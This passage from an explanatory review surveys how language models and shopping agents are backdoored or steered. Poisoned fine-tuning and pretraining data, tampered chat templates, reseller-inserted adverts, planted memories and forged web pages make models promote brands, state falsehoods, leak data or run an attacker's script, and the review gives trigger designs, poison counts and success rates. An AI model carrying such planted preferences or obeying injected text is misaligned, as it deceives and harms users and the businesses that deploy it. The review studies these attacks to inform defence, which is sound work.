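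The damage was mostly limited to the target. Poisoning the model against OpenAI raised the share of negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%, and about Google and Anthropic by one percentage point each. A competitor who paid for this attack would hurt its rival with little harm to its own reputation. The attack in *ToxScreen* (2026) is designed for the same precision. It makes a model negative about one named person by training it on hostile answers about that person, paired with neutral answers to similar questions about other subjects. The questions include comparisons and requests for recommendations. Shoppers often come across rival brands through such questions, so the same method would suit an attack on a product.

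Larger models were no less susceptible to poisoning. With a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning, 61% of answers from the 7-billion-weight model were slanted against OpenAI, compared with 72.5% from the 65-billion-weight model. The share slanted against abortion was 16% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for clean models of the same sizes.

### One brand for a whole category

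Yan and colleagues planted opinions. Li and colleagues planted a brand name and left most of the work to a language model agent, which builds the attack in three stages:

1. It proposes an ordinary phrase to serve as the trigger, given a topic and the brand to promote.
2. It writes questions that contain the phrase and answers that name the brand, then reviews its own examples. It keeps the natural-sounding ones, rewrites the awkward ones and, after at most three rounds, throws out the rest.
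3. It fine-tunes the target model on the poisoned examples mixed with clean ones.

With 100 poisoned examples, the whole process took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing time and two cents in fees. The third stage minimises

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \ell(x, y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(\tilde{x},\,y^*)\,\in\,\hat{\mathcal{D}}} \ell(\tilde{x}, y^*)$$

𝒟 is the clean data and 𝒟̂ is the poisoned data. The loss ℓ falls as the model gives the training answer a higher probability, so minimizing the first sum trains the model to answer normal questions normally, and minimizing the second trains it to give the attacker's answer *y*\* when a question contains the trigger. The weight of the poisoned examples is λ.

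In the biased recommendation task, a question about "fast food" leads the model to mention McDonald's. Li and colleagues mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones for this task. They also tested four older attacks, most of which add odd words or fixed phrases to the question. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for this task and for the false-claim task described below.

| Poisoned examples | Brand recommendation: AutoBackdoor | Brand recommendation: four older methods | False claim: AutoBackdoor | False claim: four older methods |
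|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.67% | 52–60% | 25.49% | 35–41% |
| 50 | 66.11% | 58–78% | 90.20% | 92–98% |
| 100 | 88.95% | 77–98% | 95.33% | 97–100% |
| 200 | 96.34% | 95–99% | 98.33% | 98–100% |

An unpoisoned Llama already names McDonald's in 33.44% of its answers to such questions, so the ten poisoned examples that raised the rate to about 60% added about 27 points. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ten examples gave a rate of 30.84%, which may be no effect at all. A model that picked fast-food chains at random would name McDonald's far less than a third of the time, so Llama had already learned to favor this famous chain before it was poisoned. The researchers nonetheless call the unpoisoned rate no better than random guessing.

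An answer counts as a success if it mentions McDonald's in a sensible way, even if it also lists three competitors. The test set had about 50 questions, so a two-point gap between methods can be a difference of one answer. The poisoned model almost always mentions the brand, but a mention is weaker evidence than a purchase in the sneaker experiments.

The older methods succeeded about as often as AutoBackdoor, and with 200 examples, three of the four did slightly better. Li and colleagues claim that AutoBackdoor's advantage is how natural its examples look. GPT-4 scored the poisoned questions from 1, for an obvious trigger, to 5, for no visible trace. AutoBackdoor's questions always scored 5, while the older methods' scored between 2 and 3.7 in this task. AutoBackdoor's high score was almost guaranteed, because a plain question about fast food contains nothing odd. GPT-4 did not rate the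 answers, which contain the promotion.

The comparison also underrates virtual prompt injection, one of the four older methods. Li and colleagues' version puts a fixed phrase about OpenAI before the question, and GPT-4 gave it a lower score for that. In the original attack, the topic itself was the trigger, and the questions were as ordinary as AutoBackdoor's.

The two kinds of trigger also differ in the range of questions that activate them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates *syntactic* triggers, which depend on particular words, from *semantic* ones, which depend on meaning, and ranks virtual prompt injection as the leading semantic attack. Li and colleagues call their triggers semantic, but every poisoned question contains the exact phrase, so their tests do not show whether a customer who asked for a burger place would activate the backdoor. To reach those customers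 too, an attacker would need poisoned questions that cover the topic in many wordings, like those Yan and colleagues used.

The researchers' follow-up test used five well-known brands: McDonald's, Tesla for electric cars, Nike for sportswear, Starbucks for coffee shops and Apple for AI companies. With 200 examples, success rates ranged from 91.6% to 96.8%, while the clean model named these brands in 26% to 36% of answers. An unknown seller probably has the most to gain from a backdoor, but none of these tests covers one.

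The attack also worked on models whose weights are private. Li and colleagues uploaded their data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got success rates of 97.96% on GPT-4o-mini with 100 examples and 99.85% on GPT-4o with 200. OpenAI has since superseded both models, but the result still matters for any business that fine-tunes a commercial model on a data set bought from a supplier, since that business would be the victim of such an attack.

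### Confident false statements

In Li and colleagues' second task, hallucination injection, the trigger is a question about AI companies, and the poisoned model answers that McDonald's is one of them. In one sample answer, it describes McDonald's as one of the top AI companies driving global innovation and contributing to economic growth.

Ten poisoned examples made Llama-3.1-8B falsely list McDonald's as an AI company in about a quarter of its answers, and 50 raised that to 90%. A clean model would hardly ever make this claim, so nearly all of the 90% is due to the attack. Fifty examples had a smaller effect on the brand preference, which rose only about 33 percentage points above the clean model's. Since Llama learned a link between McDonald's and AI that it didn't already have from a few dozen examples, getting a model to promote an obscure brand might not be much harder than getting it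 to promote a famous one.

Of the other two models, Mistral-7B made the claim every time after 50 examples, while Qwen-2.5-7B made it in only 43.73% of answers after 100 examples and 63.14% after 200. At 100 examples, AutoBackdoor's 43.73% on Qwen was lower than the 46.86% and 48.67% of two older methods, although Li and colleagues write that it beat both. They do not explain why Qwen learned the fast-food preference about as well as the other models but was harder to train to make this claim.

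A chatbot's false claim that McDonald's is an AI company would be unlikely to affect what people buy. An attacker with a commercial aim would choose a claim that customers might believe, such as a recall of a rival's product or a missing safety certificate. Li and colleagues did not test a claim of this kind, although their attack succeeded about 98% of the time with 200 examples in separate tests on medical misinformation and financial fraud. The nearest evidence on rivals is the work on OpenAI by Yan and colleagues, whose model seldom had to state a falsehood because it could select unflattering facts and raise doubts.

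### A mark in the title

In Li and colleagues' third task, the person who benefits from the attack inserts the trigger. A model reviews scientific papers, and a certain sentence in the abstract makes it recommend acceptance regardless of quality. This worked in at most 56% of cases, even with half of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The researchers suspect that the length of a paper dilutes the trigger. In BadRec, the attack in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, the beneficiary also inserts the trigger, but in a much shorter text, the title of an item for sale.

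The recommenders they attacked receive a list of a user's past choices and a pool of candidates, and return the item the user is likely to want next. In a poisoned example, a fake user has a history of random clicks or one copied from another user, and the correct answer is always an item with the mark in its title. The mark can be a few characters, a word or a sentence. Because the histories have nothing in common, only the mark predicts the answer, and the model learns to ignore the user's taste whenever the mark appears. The training objective is the same as Li and colleagues', with λ set to 1.

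The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data for LLaRA, a recommender, using records of films, music and games. They then put the mark on one randomly chosen item in each pool. The poisoned recommender picked that item 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the data and the kind of mark, while an unpoisoned one picked it at most 7.4% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests never fell by more than one percentage point and usually rose. On the music data, the clean recommender predicted the user's actual next choice 47.5% of the time, and the poisoned versions did so 46.7% to 52.1% of the time. A second recommender, TALLRec, answers only yes or no about each item. One poisoned example among 16 was usually enough to change its answer from no to yes for a marked item.

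In the scenario the researchers describe, an engineer at a shopping platform plants the backdoor and then sells the mark to retailers. The engineer can train the model first and find buyers later, and a seller can turn the promotion on or off by adding the mark to its listing or removing it. By contrast, the training data for the sneaker and fast-food backdoors includes the name of the brand to promote, so those attacks need a buyer before training. The tests do not show what happens when two sellers in the same pool have bought the mark, because only one item carried it. They also do not cover shop goods, where price and ratings would matter too.

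A publicly visible trigger can expose the seller. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need one. A language model rewrites the item's title in the style of titles the recommender already tends to favour, while keeping it natural and true to the item. Plausible fake customer histories then link the item to others that the recommender favours. Because there is no shared trigger, each item needs its own campaign, and an insider has no trigger to sell.

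### Adverts added on the way to the model

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes two routes for *advertisement embedding attacks*, which insert adverts, propaganda or false answers into a model's replies. The first is through a reseller that offers cheap access to several commercial models and forwards each question to the company that runs the model. A dishonest reseller, or a hacker who has broken into an honest one, can add a hidden instruction and a list of things to promote to the question, and can also edit the answer before it reaches the user. The second is to alter an open model and republish it under an attractive name.

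For the reseller route, Guo and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5. The tampered service recommended a gambling site when asked for investment advice and a sponsor's pills when asked about losing weight. It also answered some factual questions incorrectly. Guo and colleagues showed these as individual examples and gave no success rate. For the second route, they fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 on false history and hate speech, which took an hour on a consumer graphics card. The models reproduced almost 100% of the planted answers. However, that test contained no adverts, and repeating a memorised answer is easier than applying a rule to new questions, as the models of Yan and colleagues had to do.

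By the definition used so far, only the altered model contains a backdoor. The reseller leaves the model unchanged and attaches an explicit instruction to get the effect that virtual prompt injection gets through training. Which works better depends on the model. Attaching the negative instruction to a clean Alpaca made 21% of its answers about OpenAI negative, compared with 72% from poisoning. With text-davinci-003, which followed instructions better, attaching it gave 76.5%. As models get better at following instructions, an attacker who controls the connection has less reason to train a backdoor into them.

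The reseller's customers may blame the wrong company. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user posts a screenshot of an offensive answer from a resold ChatGPT, and readers who do not know a reseller was involved blame OpenAI. A hidden advert would cause similar harm on a smaller scale.

### What a user could notice

| Attack | Trigger | Payload | What could look odd to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
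| Virtual prompt injection | Any question on the chosen topic | An answer slanted for or against it | Very little in one answer, which may contain nothing false |
| AutoBackdoor | An ordinary phrase in the question | One brand named, or a false claim | A familiar brand looks normal; a user who checks could catch a false claim |
| BadRec | A mark in the item's title | That item recommended whatever the user's taste | Stray characters in the title, or a poor match |
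| Advertisement embedding | A question that matches the attacker's list | A link or product inserted in the answer | An advert or link that the question did not call for |

A payload that fits the question is harder to notice and may be easier to plant. Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to insert a fixed, pointless line into any Python code it wrote. With 520 poisoned examples, it did so in only 39.6% of answers, while the teacher model did so in 95.7% when explicitly told to. They suggest that the model learned the line poorly because it had nothing to do with the task. An attacker would therefore probably need more poisoned data to advertise a casino to people who ask about the weather than to advertise a hamburger chain to people who ask about fast food, and would probably get caught sooner.

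BadRec's mark is the only trigger in the table that someone other than the user must write, so it is the only one a shopper could see before the recommendation arrives. Many product titles already contain codes and model numbers, so a short mark would be harder to notice than a whole sentence.

The payloads tested so far are also fairly crude. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) includes a checklist for judging whether a chatbot's answer manipulates a buyer. It covers affiliated products presented as neutral advice, adverts disguised as casual mentions, and a single product recommended where a balanced choice was due. AutoBackdoor's fast-food answers and the tampered Gemini's pill recommendations would fail on the last of these. The checklist also covers making the favoured product look better by placing an unattractive decoy beside it, and stressing convenience to play down the price. None of the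 four attacks used either tactic, although an attacker could write both into a virtual prompt. An answer with a decoy would even seem more balanced than one that named a single brand.

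## How much poisoned data is needed, and how could it reach a deployed agent?

The attacks described so far used between a handful and 125,000 poisoned examples. These numbers are hard to compare because each study mixed its poisoned examples with a different amount of clean data. The attacker must also be able to get the examples into the training data, which is much easier by some routes than by others.

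### A count, a share of the task, a share of everything

Researchers measure poison by the number of examples, by their share of the training data for one task, or by their share of all the training data. Yang and colleagues call the task share the *relative* poisoning ratio and the overall share the *absolute* one. Their clean data held 1,866 traces, 351 of them for shopping, so for 50 poisoned traces the two shares are

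$$\frac{50}{351+50}\approx 12.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50}{1866+50}\approx 2.6\%$$

The count matters most to the attacker, who has to produce 50 traces and get a developer to accept them. The poisoned share of the shopping traces, 12.5%, shows how much clean shopping data works against the planted rule. The share of all traces, 2.6%, matters for checking the data, because a reviewer who read 100 traces at random would expect to find two or three poisoned ones.

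In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The sneaker Query-Attack also remained effective when its poisoned examples were mixed with ordinary conversations.

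This rule is less reliable for commercial backdoors. The clean examples in the experiment by Souly and colleagues do not contain the trigger phrase, so they never contradict the poisoned ones. But an ordinary word such as "sneakers" also appears in clean data, where honest examples can weaken the backdoor. When Yan and colleagues poisoned a chatbot to slant its answers about Joe Biden, honest examples about him halved the slanted answers. An attacker would probably need more than 50 traces to backdoor an agent that had learned from thousands of honest sneaker sessions.

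### Which examples the attacker picks

Some sets of poisoned examples work far better than others of the same size, so knowing the number of examples isn't enough to predict an attack's success. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, planted three different payloads in LLaMA-3-8B: refusing harmless requests, answering with a command that deletes files, and agreeing to harmful requests. For each payload, they fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and changed only which examples they used. Success ranged from 3% to 80%.

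The 80% success rate is for the refusal payload, with nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones. With nine examples picked at random, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on average.

The attacker's problem is to find the best set *S*\* of *k* examples in a pool 𝒫:

$$S^{*}=\underset{S\subseteq\mathcal{P},\ |S|=k}{\arg\max}\; R(S)$$

*R*(*S*) is the attack success rate of a model fine-tuned on the clean data plus *S*. Measuring it for one set takes a complete training run, and a pool of 900 examples contains about 10²¹ different sets of nine, so nobody can try them all. Scoring the examples one at a time and taking the best does not work well either, because the examples affect each other:

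$$R(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}+\cdots$$

Here *c* is a constant, *aᵢ* is the effect of example *i* by itself, and the dots stand for the effects of larger groups. The term *bᵢⱼ* is negative when the effects of two examples largely overlap and positive when their combined effect is more than the sum of their separate effects. These interactions can be large. In a smaller version of the refusal test, the researchers built up a strong set one example at a time. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example gave 0%.

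Their search method, SAILS, avoids most of the training runs. The researchers fine-tune the target model on a few hundred random sets and measure each result. They then train a small language model to predict a set's strength from its text and use it to rank 500,000 new sets. They test only the top few, add those results to the predictor's training data and repeat. One search with 1,500 training runs took about 76 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which they price at $75 to $150.

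Most published backdoor tests choose poisoned examples at random, as do defenders measuring how much poison a model can tolerate. This measures typical harm, but an attacker who can test sets in advance will choose a more effective one. In the smaller refusal test, 82% of random sets had no effect and the average success rate was 4%, so a defender who tried one random set of four examples would probably conclude that four examples are harmless. SAILS found a set of four that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 39% for the best of 1,500 random sets.

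Yang and colleagues screened their poisoned traces for quality, not for their effect on the model, so the sneaker results may understate the risk. With other traces, the Observation-Attack's success rate might not have plateaued at about 50%.

The strong sets can also stop working when clean data is added. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without adding poison, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in training that used the whole dataset for every update. With small random batches, which is how developers normally train, it still reached 71% in some runs. This is probably because averaging over the whole dataset dilutes the poison at every update, whereas a small batch that happens to contain a poisoned example pushes the model strongly towards the poisoned behaviour. The claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters therefore depends partly on batch size.

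### Two traces and a 690-dollar pair of sneakers

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a shopping agent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on about 350 clean traces from WebShop, the simulated shop that Yang and colleagues used. The planted rule was to buy a particular $690 pair of designer sneakers whenever a customer asked for any sneakers, regardless of the size, colour or budget the customer gave.

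The researchers made 200 poisoned sessions. Each began with a real sneaker request, followed directly by a search for the designer sneakers by name, a visit to their page and a purchase. A poison set was any two of these sessions, so there were 19,900 possible sets. For each trial, the researchers mixed one set with the same 200 clean traces, so that poison made up about 1% of the mixture. They trained the agent on the mixture 30 times over, then gave it 100 new sneaker requests in the simulated shop.

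| How the two poisoned sessions were picked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random, median of 750 pairs | 0% |
| At random, mean | 8.5% |
| At random, 90th percentile | 27% |
| At random, 95th percentile | 66% |
| At random, best of 750 | 84% |
| By the trained predictor, best pick | 91% |

The researchers trained the predictor on the 750 random pairs and used it to rank all 19,900. They tested the ten top-ranked pairs, and the nine results they list range from 67% to 91%.

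Most of the attacker's gain comes from testing, because trying 750 random pairs and keeping the best would have given 84%. An attacker who wrote two sessions without testing them would usually have achieved nothing. All the trials together would cost several hundred dollars at the prices above.

Muhamed and colleagues counted a session as a success if the designer brand's name appeared anywhere in it, without checking that the agent completed the purchase, so 91% is an upper limit on sales. A real seller would choose a far subtler payload, since a customer with an $80 budget would notice a $690 charge. A rule that preferred one of several pairs at the right price would be harder to notice, but the experiment does not show whether two traces are enough to train an agent to follow it.

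An attacker who does not know which model the victim uses also loses most of the advantage of rehearsal. Muhamed and colleagues tested ten poison sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets on nine other models. The best chosen set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for the refusal and harmful-compliance payloads, and on four for the deletion command, but many of the differences were small.

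The researchers planted the refusal payload even in Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, through a commercial fine-tuning service that hides the weights. With two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, random pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best pair found in 200 trials succeeded 72% of the time.

### Suppliers and insiders

Outsiders contribute to the data developers use for fine-tuning, including public datasets, the work of paid annotators and records of what users did. Of the routes open to outsiders, fine-tuning data suits a seller best. The poisoned examples concern the task the seller wants to influence, and a few dozen or fewer can be enough. They also enter late in training, so little clean training follows that might weaken the rule they teach.

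The seller still has to supply data to the right company or pay an existing supplier. An investigator could trace both the commercial relationship and the data delivery. A shop that trains on its own customers' sessions is easier to reach because anyone can pose as a customer, but an outsider has little control over which sessions the shop keeps.

An insider faces fewer obstacles. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web pages. A contractor or employee who works on the training would know the base model and the clean data. That person could run *Pick Your Poison*'s trials on the actual target and might need only two poisoned examples.

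This is the most dependable route for planting a precise commercial preference. But for an insider who can already edit the agent's standing instructions, a backdoor is worth the extra work only if someone is likely to inspect those instructions, or if the preference has to remain after the insider leaves the company.

### Text on the open web

In *pretraining*, the stage before any fine-tuning, a language model learns from a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. A seller could influence this stage without a contract with the developer if the seller's web pages ended up in that text.

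Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their pretraining text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger string. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

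In a second experiment, the backdoor made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Neither payload resembles a product recommendation. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that attackers must still get their text into the training data, and that its effect must survive later defences.

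Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They pretrained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that types commands on a computer, using fine-tuning, training on human preferences and practice on command-line tasks. The payload was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

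They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which users of that company's machines would supply themselves. This table compares their results for the largest model with those of Souly and colleagues.

| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of pretraining text | Payload | Result |
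|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, pretraining only | 250 | 0.00016% | Gibberish | Worked in every run |
| 4 billion weights, trained on as an agent | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Run the attacker's script | 1.4% of requests (rare string) |
| 4 billion weights, trained on as an agent | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Run the attacker's script | 10.5% (rare string), 92.7% (ordinary paths) |

The 250 documents and the 2,500 contained similar amounts of text, around half a million tokens, because the documents in the second study were shorter. That much poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in a freshly pretrained model but had almost no effect on an agent that had gone through the usual later training. The two studies used different payloads, triggers and models, and the 1.4% comes from a single run. Even so, 250 documents is not a good estimate of what a seller would need to bias a shopping agent.

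In the second study, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if the payload appeared in any of them. That measure suits an attacker who needs to break into a machine only once. A seller earns money per sale, so the success rate per attempt matters more, and 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with only about 8% per attempt.

Two other findings matter more for commerce. Documents that stated the rule as fact in plain prose worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it, with success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% for the ordinary paths. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest.

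A seller could write prose of that kind without thinking of it as an attack. Web pages that repeat, in many styles, that a certain shoe is the one to buy for running are ordinary marketing, and they have the same form as the more effective poison. However, a great deal of web text recommends other brands of running shoe, whereas very little tells an agent what to do with the file paths in the experiment.

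A planned attack through pretraining is therefore a poor choice for a seller. It might take hundreds of thousands of pages, the seller could not control which developer collected them, and a model trained on them would take months or longer to reach customers. The more likely danger is that heavy promotion on the web gradually tilts models towards the brands that publish most, without anyone planting a rule. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can plant behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string. A preference for a brand name is close to such a string, but weighing that brand against a customer's needs is not.

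### Models and files on public hubs

An attacker who publishes a whole model, as *BadAgent* and the work on multi-step trigger chains assume, can poison any share of its training data. The attacker can instead publish just an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already have.

Evidence on how well these attacks work is uneven. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran several of them under the same conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They found that editing a model's weights directly, which had worked on earlier models, has less effect on modern open models. They also found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size.

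The bigger obstacle for a seller is getting people to use the model. Businesses can already download models from well-known companies, so an unknown publisher would have to offer something better or more convenient. Backdoor training made some shopping agents score higher on ordinary tasks, so a poisoned model could well be attractive. But the publisher cannot tell whether anyone will use it to run a shop. Publishing a poisoned model makes more sense for someone who plans to sell the preference to several brands than for one brand acting alone.

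An attacker can plant a backdoor without any poisoned training data by altering the chat template packaged with a downloadable model. Fogel and colleagues did this by adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model behaves identically. They tested four common programs for running such models, and the backdoor worked in all of them. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

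Their tests on agents are closer to shopping than either pretraining study. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock shop. The words on the checkout page activated the template, so nobody had to type a trigger. In all four trials, the payload sent the customer's card details to the attacker, and the purchase then went through normally.

In a larger test, with agents in roles including finance and e-commerce, the template included an instruction to prefer a tool supplied by the attacker. Mistral-8B preferred that tool in 83% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, compared with 17.2% without tampering, and Qwen3-8B was the most resistant of the three. An instruction to prefer a seller's booking service would have much the same form, but Fogel and colleagues did not test one.

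This is the cheapest route and requires the least skill. It reaches only businesses that run such files themselves, because a shop that pays for online access to a commercial model never loads one. It also exposes the seller more than poisoned weights would. The roughly 180,000 collections of these files on Hugging Face contain only 3,130 different templates, so an altered one would stand out to anyone who compared it with the original. The added lines are readable text, and for a paid promotion they would have to include the name of the brand, product or website that benefits.

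## Can an agent be steered without changing its model?

An attacker can steer an agent without changing its model by planting text in its context, the text the model works from during a task. This text can enter through the agent's memory, a document store, a tool's reply or a web page.

Planted text can still work like a backdoor that responds to a trigger. An agent's memory or document store usually holds more than the model can take in at once, so a search component called a *retriever* picks the few entries that best match the current request. It returns an entry about running shoes when the user asks about running shoes, but not when the user asks about hotels. The topic serves as the trigger, and the retriever does the matching that a backdoored model does in its weights.

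*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this principle. The attacker needs a single interaction with the agent and no permission to read or edit the memory store. One part of the planted text makes the retriever fetch it for questions on a chosen topic, and a second part, a short command, steers the answer. The attack worked on several memory systems and models and did not affect answers on other topics. It therefore meets the two conditions that define a backdoor, without changing the model's weights.

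### Why planted memories last

Feng and colleagues write the feedback between an agent's planning, memory and tool stages as a rule for what the model sees next:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t,\ m_t,\ o_t\}$$

Here *x*ₜ is everything the model can see at step *t*, *p*ₜ is its plan, *m*ₜ is the memory it retrieves and *o*ₜ is a tool's reply. BackdoorAgent replaces one stage with an attacked version, leaves the other two unchanged and logs the whole run. The researchers used it to run seven published attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, make driving decisions and use websites.

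The persistence figures given earlier for a GPT-based agent (43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools) come from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The abstract describes them as trigger persistence, but in the source table they are average attack success rates. They measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps the trigger survived.

The choice of attacks also affects these averages. The planning figure comes from a single attack. The tool figure averages two attacks, which succeeded about 88% and 33% of the time, and the stronger one succeeded more often than the memory attacks did on average. Memory attacks succeeded more often than tool attacks on Claude and Gemini models, equally often on Qwen models, and slightly less often on DeepSeek models (39% against 42%).

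The averages don't show the results for the website task, which are more relevant to a shopping agent. There, the three memory attacks succeeded 4% to 9% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 87% to 97% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, and never on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 78% is not an estimate of how often someone could make a shopping agent buy the wrong thing.

Feng and colleagues attribute the strength of memory attacks to repetition. An agent that consults its memory at every step puts the planted text back into its context each time, whereas it may replace a plan after one step and may never call the same tool again. Their measurements fit this explanation, since runs with memory attacks used the most text as the trigger grew stronger.

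An instruction stored in an agent's memory can also affect later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning over many sessions, gives the example of an agent that obeys a hidden instruction and leaks an invoice. Without memory, the agent may leak only that invoice, but if it stores the instruction, it can repeat the leak. Attack success varied substantially between memory systems, so the software that decides what to store and fetch matters as well as the model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false facts about the user, which could influence answers and actions after the original content was gone.

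Defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks that plant text in an assistant's memory, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). One likely reason is that a filter has its best chance of catching the text when it first arrives from outside. In a later conversation, the stored version reaches the assistant as existing information about its user.

### What works on a search agent

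An agent that searches the web can encounter planted text without having stored any. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such text leads to a recommendation. Its framework, SearchGEO, has 44 ordinary requests for a product or service, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular brand.

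The agents searched a stored copy of real Google results, and the researchers replaced one or three of the ten results with their own pages. The researchers tested 13 models on 308 cases each, including 264 attacks and 44 clean runs for comparison. They used five types of attack, one of which had two versions.

| Attack | What the attacker fakes | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
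|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, worded as an instruction | Parts of a page's code that a human visitor does not see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text, worded as a factual claim | The same parts of the code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | The short summary in the search results, but not the page itself | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
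| Fake consensus | Three pages of different kinds that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Only the attack in the first row is prompt injection, and it almost never worked. The other attacks give the model false evidence rather than commands and let it draw the conclusion. The two versions of the hidden text offer the clearest comparison because they were in the same places on the same pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, the version worded as a claim succeeded eight times as often as the version worded as a command. Model makers have trained their systems to refuse commands from web pages, but a search agent has to use claims from web pages to be useful.

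Agreement between sources matters more than their prominence. On Gemini 3 Flash, fake consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Copies of a single forged authority did not raise the success rate, and moving the planted pages up or down the results made no significant difference. An attacker therefore gains more from a few low-effort pages that look unrelated than from one polished page.

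The success rate across all the attacks ranged from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, recommended the attacker's brand 12.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that customers who choose a cheaper model may be getting a less safe one without knowing it.

The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8%, searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and the researchers suggest that it relied on its training. That would protect it less when the product is new to it. In a smaller test, agents had to recommend an add-on for an AI assistant after three planted sources praised one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake add-on in 17 of 18 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.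 But Claude's caution also worked against honest suppliers, as it wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real assistant, or its add-ons in eight of ten cases with no attack under way.

The success rates leave out some of the attacks' influence, because 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim, compared with a clean run. The rates may also overstate the threat, because the researchers assumed that the attacker's pages were already in the search results, which a real seller would have to work or pay for. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the tested models and was also used to write the attack pages and judge the answers, though Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same judgement on every case in a sample.

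A standing instruction to check sources and look for hidden commands helped somewhat, cutting attack success from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The effect of the surrounding software varied by model. OpenClaw's default set-up raised the success of forged authority by about 32 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it on the two other models tested.

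### When the agent can see the better product

The agents in SearchGEO had little way of checking claims about an unfamiliar brand. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a list of options that included the correct answer. Their benchmark, BiasRecBench, has 200 cases each for shopping, hiring and reviewing scientific papers. In a shopping case, one product meets every requirement in the customer's request and the others each miss one. The researchers attached extra text to one of the inferior products, or moved it to the top or bottom of the list, and measured how often the model still chose the best product.

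| Change to an inferior product | Kind of influence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to choose it | Instruction | 86.5% → 40.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 88.0% |
| A claim of very high sales | False evidence | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
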